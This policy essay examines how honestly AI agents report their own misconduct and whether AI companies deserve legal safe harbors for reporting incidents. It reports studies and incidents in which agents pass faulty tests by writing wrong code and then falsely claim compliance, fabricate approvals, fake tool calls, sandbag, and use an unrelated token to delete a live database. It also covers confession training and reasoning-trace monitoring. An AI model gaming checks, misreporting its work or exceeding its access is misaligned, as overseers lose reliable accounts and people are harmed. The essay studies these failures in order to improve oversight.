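Even a company that fully describes its own decisions relies on the agent for part of the account, because the agent's closing report is often the first description anyone reads of what it did. Just culture protects people so that they will report honestly. The same protection could make an AI agent's reports more honest only if something like punishment makes them less honest.

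### How honestly agents report now

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agent had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but the task was accepted only when all five tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five models cheated in 467 runs, mostly by writing code that gave the wrong answer required by the faulty test. The agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97 percent of those runs, but clearly explained it in its report in only 30 percent. In 22 percent, its report described the rule-breaking code as following the specification.

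*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organizations, on tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In a sample of 178 runs that ended in a violation, the final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 and disclosed the violation in 67. Nearly all the other reports described the action without mentioning that it broke a rule. One agent sent a status update to more than 6,000 email subscribers without the required approval, then reported that the update was still a draft.

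Reports from real work have similar problems, though not always because the agent is hiding something. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. They also describe an agent that claimed to have fixed a database with missing tables, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The agent then found that its new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. Leniency would not have improved that report, because the agent had not yet discovered that its repair had failed.

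Agents that do recognize a violation vary greatly in how candidly they report it. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs and disclosed it at least partly every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never explained the conflict clearly. Both had the same instructions and faced the same consequences, so the difference probably comes from their training.

### Training as the counterpart of punishment

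In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt. The training process then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely, so a low score is the nearest thing a model has to punishment.

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how penalties can discourage honest reports. Suppose an act carries a penalty *k* of 10, and the grader catches an unreported act with a probability *p* of 0.2. An agent that reports the act still receives a share *s* of the penalty, but earns a reward *r* of 1 for honesty.

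- Silence costs *p* × *k* on average, which is 2.
- Reporting costs *s* × *k* − *r*, which is 10*s* − 1.

An agent does better by reporting when *s* is below *p* + *r*/*k*, which is 0.3 with these numbers. If an agent that reports still receives the full penalty, it loses 9, much more than it would by staying silent. If it receives only a fifth of the penalty, it loses 1, which is less than it would lose by staying silent.

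Leniency therefore matters most when detection is poor. If the grader caught 80 percent of unreported acts, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and a discount of just over a tenth would be enough. Adding a penalty for concealment also raises the threshold. If it doubled the penalty for getting caught, the expected penalty for silence would be 4, and the agent would do better to report for any *s* below 0.5.

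A technologist deciding whether to tell her manager about a mislabeled tube might weigh these reasons. For a model, they describe which of two habits training will tend to strengthen over many attempts. The model does not have to weigh them or fear anything, since behavior that scores better becomes more common whether or not anything in the model anticipates the score.

Protection for a model also has to be in place before the incident, whereas a hospital can announce an amnesty after an error and receive reports the next day. An agent that has just deleted a database will give the account its training has disposed it to give, and a developer's later decision to be lenient can affect only later training.

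A developer could still try stating the consequences in the prompt, and some models do respond to this, as Mythos 5 did when Anthropic's investigators told it that no outsider would see its answer. Ozer and Nti told some of their agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 runs to 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97 to 75 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated about as often as before, but when they cheated, they mentioned the risk of detection far more often in their reasoning. These comparisons between models were exploratory, and the preregistered effect across five models together was not statistically significant after correction.

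### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest experiment to just culture for a model. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI asked it for a second output, called a confession. In it the model listed the instructions its answer should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted any doubts. A separate grader scored the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affected the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for it, and keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

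OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model had misbehaved in a hypothetical 40 percent of cases, it would have concealed or missed about one violation in nine. That would still be far better than the reports in Lee and colleagues' sample, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

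In a further experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both answers and confessions to test whether the model would learn to fool the confession grader too. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader counted words inaccurately, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. During training, the grader became worse at judging the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

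Barak and colleagues think this happened because telling the truth was easier than lying well. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Faking is then more likely to be rewarded. When the model has to confess, a false denial might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the trick, which a grader can check more easily than it can find the trick unaided. Confessing is more likely to be rewarded than denying if the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time. This argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to demonstrate, and a more capable model might find it easy to lie convincingly.

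Marx observed that hospital staff report their own violations last, after broken equipment and honest errors. OpenAI's model, by contrast, was better at confessing to violations it had noticed than to mistakes. It mostly failed to confess when an instruction was ambiguous or it had not realized that anything was wrong. Confession training can remove a reason to conceal, but a model still cannot report a problem it does not know about.

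A model can also confess to an act without confessing its reason. Barak and colleagues tested a newer version of the method on a task in which the model learned that the company would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training, but Barak and colleagues read them and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay under the limit. An investigator would need that reason to tell a knowing violation from a lack of skill.

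These experiments do not show how much the exemption from penalty contributed to the improvement. OpenAI compared its model with one trained in the same way but without confessions. It would also need to compare it with a model whose confessions counted against its main reward. Without that comparison, the improvement may have come mostly from rewarding honesty. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept on a limited scale.

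### Honesty learned by practice

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) made GPT-4.1 candid through training, with no penalty to waive. They trained it on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it truthfully said, when asked, whether its answer was right. They then gave the model longer jobs with a second objective, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline or sharing a user's location with an outside address, and ordered it to keep that objective secret.

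When Li and colleagues questioned the original model directly, it always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted to one. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an interrogation misses a hidden objective or reports one that isn't there, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the job.

Practice at admitting small mistakes also made the model more likely to admit much larger secrets. The effect mostly disappeared when the model practiced admitting errors that someone else had written for it and that it had not learned to make. It also mostly disappeared when the admissions were true but contradicted what the model believed. The training seems to have taught the model to report what it believed, so its admissions could be wrong even when they were sincere.

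The training that made GPT-4.1 more candid also made it less obedient to developers. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer 72 percent of the time before the training and 61 percent after it. That is a serious drawback for an agent whose limits are written in the developer's instructions. The drop also complicates the main result, because confessing in these tests meant disobeying an order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues think that weaker obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. They do not know whether the method would reveal an objective that a model had acquired in training, because the objectives they tested were always written in the prompt.

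### Keeping reasoning traces away from graders

A model gives a confession when asked, but its reasoning trace is more like notes that investigators happen to be able to read. Penalizing bad reasoning in the trace can teach the model to hide it, so a developer that wants honest traces has a reason not to penalize them.

OpenAI intends to follow this policy. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* states that the company avoids "penalizing misaligned reasoning" during reinforcement learning. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace. The analysis also discloses that automated graders accidentally scored some traces during the training of models OpenAI later released. The company says it has corrected this and found no clear evidence that the traces became less useful for monitoring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading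 CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis after discussions with staff at both organizations.

The policy does not guarantee a readable trace, because GPT-6 Astra showed skill at altering its reasoning. TNW (2026) also mentions reports that OpenAI may have deliberately limited how much of the model's output could be seen, to make it more capable. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and promised to write more.

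Barak and colleagues regard confessions and traces as complementary. Confessions may still work if future models reason in ways nobody can read, and in OpenAI's experiments they worked for answers the model gave without written reasoning. But a confession follows a fixed form, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which a trace could reveal. In a preliminary comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read traces. Some of those tests were a poor match for confessions, though, because they measured whether a hint or bias, for example, had influenced the model, not whether it had done something wrong.

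### An agent's account of its own act

Most of the confessions that reach the press did not come from this training. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes one from PocketOS, a software company that lost its database in April. A programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with its credentials and found, in a file unrelated to its task, a token that gave access to the company's cloud account. It used the token to delete the volume holding the live database, and the backups were lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and afterward the agent wrote a confession that listed the principles it had violated.

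Brinsa prefers a more ordinary explanation, which is that PocketOS gave the agent safety rules but left within its reach a token that could delete live data, and the cloud platform did not ask for a second confirmation. The agent's confession adds little to this, because an agent that can see its rules and a record of its actions can match one to the other, as any careful reader could. The resulting list may be accurate without explaining why the agent used the token.

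Some evidence suggests that models can produce admissions this way. Li and colleagues gave their trained model transcripts of jobs that the original GPT-4.1 had done and questioned it as if the work were its own. It detected the secret objectives only slightly less well than in its own work, although it recovered fewer of the details. The objectives were written in the transcripts, so the model could find them by reading. Barak and colleagues hope that a model confessing about its own work can also draw on internal processing that never became text, but they had not yet measured how much this helps.

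How an investigator asks a question can also change the answer. Ozer and Nti offered models a choice between a small sum now and a larger one later, and told them they were under pressure. The models' choices became more impatient, but the effect was about four and a half times larger when the statement about pressure came as a follow-up than when it opened a new conversation. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, an investigator who keeps asking "Are you sure?" may get a confession for that reason alone. Li and colleagues repeated each interrogation ten times and kept the details that appeared in at least half, which removes details invented at random but not invented details that recur consistently.

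An admission doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that programming agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 56 cases, the records didn't make clear whether the original claim had been faulty. With Li and colleagues' method, a model's admission to a secret objective shows what someone told it to do, but not whether it succeeded. Promises about future conduct are even weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming runs.

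Investigators should therefore check an agent's account against logs, preferably ones the agent could not write to. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Muse Glimmer 30B had to file a regulatory return that still needed the finance chief's signature. It added a note saying the finance chief had approved the return by email, which he had not, and submitted it. Its final report presented the approval as fact, so an investigator who checked the report only against the note would have found that they agreed. Lee and colleagues caught the violation by using audit logs and the final state of the server. Wijk and colleagues found a similar problem in the Hugging Face attack. According to Ozer and Nti's summary of their report, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls.

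Companies also have to keep the logs until someone needs them. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar notes that companies commonly keep them for 90 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. If OpenAI had notified Australia a week later, the agent's own account might have been hard to check.

### Correcting the act without penalizing the report

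Critics can object that leniency leaves the misconduct in place, and the experiments support this. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", and Li and colleagues' model pursued its secret objectives about as successfully after the training as before. Rewarding a model only for admitting violations could even encourage it to commit more of them. OpenAI avoids this by rewarding accuracy, so a model that truthfully reports following its instructions also scores well.

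The better approach is for a developer to correct the act using evidence other than the agent's report. The earlier calculation assumed that a report exposed the act to some share of the penalty. Suppose instead that the grader never sees the report. The grader still catches one act in five, so the average penalty is 2 whether or not the agent reports the act, and an honest report earns a reward of 1. Any reward above zero now makes reporting worthwhile, and the average penalty is the same as it was for an agent that kept silent. The Aviation Safety Reporting System relies on a similar separation, since pilots' reports go to NASA and not to the agency that can fine them.

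The separation is easy to lose, because a developer that reads a confession will be tempted to look up the run and lower its score. If it did this for half of the confessed acts that the grader had missed, the chance of a penalty after a report would rise from 20 to 60 percent. The expected loss would then be 5 for reporting and still 2 for silence. With these invented numbers, silence would become the better policy once the developer followed up more than about one in eight such confessions.

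A confession may reveal a faulty test or an exposed password, which the developer can fix without changing the score of the run that revealed it. The developer can also write new tasks that tempt the model in the same way and penalize the act if it recurs, using evidence other than a confession.

Agents sometimes report problems honestly once they are told that doing so is acceptable. Ozer and Nti reran their impossible tasks with a short added instruction. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 the agent reported the problem. The instruction both established which rule took priority and promised that an honest failure would be acceptable, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment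 also tested agents that had not yet done anything wrong, and operators can't foresee every conflict.

Better detection also reduces the need for leniency. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work that preceded it. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to honest and faulty reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to look for false claims. Such a checker catches false statements without relying on the agent's willingness to admit them, though its accuracy is limited by the quality of the record.

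A developer can also take stronger measures and still protect reporting. If a hospital dismissed a technologist because of her own confession, her colleagues would hear of it and keep quiet. Withdrawing a model because of what it confessed need not discourage other models in the same way, as long as the developer does not train them to avoid such confessions.

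## Whether companies should be protected when they report

Once a developer has worked out what its agent did, it has to decide whom to tell. Unlike a model, a company can ask a lawyer about the consequences of reporting before it decides. Some researchers and officials therefore want safe harbors for AI companies, which are legal promises to reduce or waive penalties for those that report candidly. They take the idea from aviation, where it mainly protects individuals such as pilots and mechanics. After an AI incident, the engineer who set up the test, the outside evaluator and the company could each ask for similar protection, but their claims are not equally strong.

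### Who stands where the nurse stood

The engineer who misconfigures a test network is much like the technologist who forgot half of an interrupted order. Before Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, two companies misunderstood each other about whether the machines could reach the internet. Logs do not record what each side assumed, so investigators can learn it only if the people involved talk. The engineer may also have no control over how many tests the company runs or whether anyone monitors them. Protecting the engineer does little harm to the victims, because they would normally seek compensation from the company.

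A more senior person may have a weaker claim to protection. OpenAI's models had shown similar behavior more than two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An engineer who followed the usual setup in July may not have known this. A manager who knew and approved another run without stronger barriers would be harder to excuse under Reason's foresight test.

Outside evaluators are partly workers and partly operators. Irregular, for example, provided the environment for Anthropic's tests but did not train the models. An evaluator depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and often for income, so it could lose both by reporting a client's failure. A regulator's promise to waive fines would not prevent those losses. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would address part of the problem. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill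 to US lawmakers*, developers could pay registered evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result, though a developer could presumably still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time.

But an evaluator is in the same position toward outsiders as a developer is. Trajectory Labs chose to give its agents an impossible task and access to the live internet without asking Epoch AI. Unlike Epoch AI, it could have avoided the accident.

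The company has the weakest claim to leniency on grounds of fairness. A developer trains the agent, chooses the safeguards, sets the schedule and keeps the logs, whereas a nurse cannot redesign the ward. A company can also respond to the threat of penalties by paying people to search harder for dangers, whereas Marx doubted that punishment could deter someone who never noticed a danger. If the company expected a candid report to cancel the penalty, it might go ahead with a risky test that it would otherwise have postponed.

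The remaining reason to protect a company that reports is that it may be the only one that knows about an incident. The two organizations that Anthropic first reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. This reason supports protection only where protection produces information that nobody could get another way.

Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation can already receive a letter of correction instead of a fine, though passengers keep their right to sue. The airline must report the violation before the FAA learns of it another way, stop the conduct immediately and fix the problem permanently. The violation must also be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's competence.

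Anthropic might have met comparable conditions in July, since it found the break-ins itself. OpenAI would have had more difficulty. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and the earlier warning signs would have made it debatable whether the failure was inadvertent.

### What a candid report can cost

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the same details could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew.

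The federal guidance of October 2026 does not address privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate. This is sensible for each company, but a company that shares a privileged document with outsiders usually loses the privilege. The advice therefore discourages companies from sharing their frankest analysis with other developers, who may be about to make the same mistake.

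According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers companies a little reassurance, but a plaintiff may not need an admission if the report sets out the facts.

Proposals for stronger protection differ mainly in who bears the burden of it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, suggests protecting companies from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". On a narrow reading, reporting an incident would not make a company's position worse, but the company would still be liable for the damage the incident caused. The paper also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

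*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, describes an aviation-style safe harbor for Europe and a softer version. Under the softer version, the EU's AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them. This would mean fewer fines, but victims could still bring claims.

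Illinois legislators have considered a much larger concession in SB 3444, which would protect a developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Like just culture, the bill distinguishes carelessness from recklessness, but it applies the distinction to a company with control over the system. Injured people would bear losses they might otherwise have recovered from the company. The reporting condition also doesn't require candor about the incident itself, so the bill might produce little of the information that would justify the protection.

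Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick and immunity of this general kind as a carrot that companies receive in exchange for audits and disclosures. In principle, immunity lets a company be fully open, but a company can be open with investigators and still be liable to the people it harmed.

### Why the reporting rules were not enough for Hugging Face

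The most detailed recent case for changing the rules is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organization GovAI in September 2026. It uses the Hugging Face attack to show two failures. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons.

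California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. Few events qualify, as LawAI explains. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

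The last category depends on a forecast about catastrophe, which LawAI argues no developer can make with confidence. It is therefore unclear whether the category covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though they tried to hide their cheating. A company that would prefer not to report can easily resolve that doubt in its own favor. Even if the incident qualified, the report would need only the date, the reason the incident counted, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorize the office to require a technical investigation afterward.

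The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the wording alone would probably exclude an attack on a company's servers. The Commission's guidelines broaden the definition in practice by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

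The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. LawAI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is the more natural basis for the report, because OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, while the incident was under way. An attack involving only unreleased models might therefore go unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare incident.

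GovAI recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports;
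7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The brief's recommendations mostly impose duties on companies, and only the sixth offers them anything in return, so the brief is far from proposing amnesty. The duties also support one another. A near-miss rule would be of little use if it exempted testing, where most of the year's known incidents occurred, and an independent investigator can do little if the logs are gone. Better attribution would also help victims, since Hugging Face knew somebody had attacked it days before anyone established whose agents had done it.

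Near misses are the hardest of these to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have caused harm but did not. If an agent tries to access a blocked resource ten thousand times during training, a literal reading might require ten thousand reports. LawAI's proposed amendments for California address this by naming observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack. Companies would have to report these events whether or not anyone was harmed. Developers would also report near misses and any other incident that they considered important to public safety. In Executive Order N-9-26, California's governor directed state agencies to recommend a wider definition.

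A pilot makes sense because nobody has good evidence on how much a safe harbor would change AI companies' behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic published their long reports in 2026 without one, though Hugging Face had already announced the attack. To measure the effect of a safe harbor, auditors could search a random sample of each company's transcripts for incidents and check how many the company had reported. If companies in the pilot had reported 80 percent of the incidents in the sample and similar companies outside it had reported 40 percent, the protection would probably be helping. Counting reports would not settle the question, since a rise could mean more candor or more incidents.

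New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes an official body responsible for monitoring incidents and enforcing the law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the act gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards. They also want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain, because a developer that releases its model's weights often cannot see what other people's agents do with it.

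### Late notice and outside victims

Critics of leniency can point to how long victims waited. Philadelphia's police learned of the false homicide tip after 81 days, and Australia learned about the Medicare portal after 84 days. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga writes that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Critics can argue that if companies are this slow when they might face penalties, they hardly deserve a promise of leniency.

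The argument is strongest when a company knows about an incident and waits. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic had found the tip. A deadline that starts at discovery, such as California's 15 days, would not have shortened that part of the delay, and it rewards companies for not looking for incidents. LawAI therefore wants companies to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. The FAA's waiver already counts its ten days from when a pilot knew or should have known of the violation, and a safe harbor for AI companies could do the same.

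The people affected also had no part in the tests. The TechRadar contributor counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. An airline passenger knows that flying carries some risk, but the owners of the 15 computers that ran Mythos 5's malicious package had not agreed to any test. But aviation's safe harbors do not waive compensation, so this is an argument against immunity from victims' claims and a much weaker one against a reduced fine.

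Punishing companies for concealing incidents can achieve much of what immunity for reporting would. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent causes $2 million of damage to a business that has not noticed, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone will trace it to the developer. Silence then costs the developer $400,000 on average, while reporting costs the full $2 million. Immunity would remove this difference by leaving the victim with the loss. A fine for concealment would also remove it, but the fine would have to exceed $8 million. If outside auditors raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine just above $2 million would be enough. SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. With a fine of that size, reporting would cost the developer less than silence only if the chance of discovery were above two-thirds.

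Ferguson's suggestion that the FTC extend its approach to data breaches would work this way. In data-breach cases, a company can be at fault for keeping quiet about a break-in as well as for failing to prevent it. Individuals can be held responsible too. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a 2016 breach. Just culture would not have protected him, because he hid the breach deliberately. A rule against concealment is compatible with leniency for companies that come forward, and gives them another reason to do so.

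Fining companies that fail to report an incident does not guarantee good reports. A company can meet its legal duty with a few vague sentences, and a regulator will struggle to prove that the company left out what an engineer suspected. Protecting what people tell an investigator is therefore most useful after the law has forced the company to disclose that something happened.

Strict liability would also reduce the cost of reporting frankly. Suppose a frank report raises the chance that a victim can prove carelessness from 40 to 90 percent, with $2 million at stake. Under ordinary negligence law, that frankness costs the developer $1 million on average, but under strict liability it costs nothing because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. However, strict liability also makes it more expensive to reveal an incident that nobody has noticed, so it would need to be paired with a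 duty to report.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, so victims would not have to prove a defect. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Deployers, universities and end users would be exempt. Nothing that happened in 2026 would have met the usual thresholds for catastrophic harm. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that the disclosed incidents have involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The model bill would therefore not affect how candid companies are about the smaller events they could learn most from.

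Some legislators support both reporting and easier lawsuits. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, in July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals with independent evaluation and reporting. In October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

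### The federal government's demands and offers

The Trump administration has moved between threats and incentives. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described it in mid-October as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had told developers that month to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents.

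The federal guidance that followed on October 16 is gentler. It advises organizations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. Once organizations have met their legal reporting duties, they can voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without authorization and why, not just on which system it entered.

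Voluntary guidance cannot guarantee that a court will ignore a report. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, so a company that ignores the reporting channel might also face legal risk. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans further work on AI-specific reporting and information sharing but has set no deadlines for its planned guidance.

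In November the task force discussed limiting liability, but accounts differ on who would be protected. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story, describes options for letting critical infrastructure providers report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) presents the move as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

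Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* gives the more specific account and quotes a statement about organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That wording fits the victims of attacks much better than the developers of the attacking agents. If Geller is right, the policy is easy to defend, because a power company that an AI agent has broken into did not train the agent and could not restrain it. The company's position is closer to the nurse's than any developer's is.

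### A protected investigation beside a liability process

One possible compromise is aviation's system, in which one body investigates without assigning blame while courts and regulators deal with fault separately. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could have asked OpenAI's managers what they knew in May and published the answer. Hugging Face could still have sued, using logs and testimony as evidence but not the investigator's conclusions. OpenAI would have gained some protection but lost control over the scope of the inquiry.

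Protected reporting depends on keeping reports away from anyone who can punish the reporter. Most AI reporting channels, existing or proposed, do not do this.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Who can act against the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | FAA |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, part of the Commission | The Commission |
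| New York's RAISE Act | The state's enforcement body | The same body |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Department of Commerce | Commerce, through a federal court |
| Federal guidance | NIST and the NSA | The FTC and others |

California comes closest to the aviation model, but SB 53 lets the office and the Attorney General pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government. The White House arrangement is more awkward. Shorouk lists Ferguson as a task force member, so the head of an agency that might sue AI companies is in the group designing how they report. The FAA had little success collecting reports itself before it gave the job to NASA.

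No US agency has a standing role investigating AI incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, proposes an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents. The nearest existing candidate is the NIST center that tests AI models. An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. METR estimated that its part of the Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, equal to 4 percent of the center's annual budget.

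Auditors will fill part of the gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. An auditor hired by a company to monitor its models can find incidents sooner. But an investigator must be free to conclude that the board ignored a warning, and a company can replace an auditor who reaches that conclusion.

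Investigators also need the power to compel evidence. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, whereas OpenAI decided which weeks the outside inquiry into Hugging Face would cover. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. LawAI wants California's emergency office to have the power to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years. The EU is ahead on access because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models directly, but the Commission can also fine the company, so its inquiry is not separate from enforcement.

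American constitutional law gives a reason to compel the company and protect the individual. A person may refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them, but the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no such right. A legislature could therefore order a developer to hand over its transcripts without offering anything in return. An engineer who feared prosecution could stay silent unless the government promised not to use the testimony against them.

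Existing whistleblower rules do not fill this gap. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate when employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These rules help an engineer who warns that the company is hiding an attack, but they don't clearly help one who admits a mistake, such as leaving a connection open. They also leave out the staff of outside evaluators. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, covers people who work for contractors, but it too is meant for people who report a breach.

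Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, but it would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

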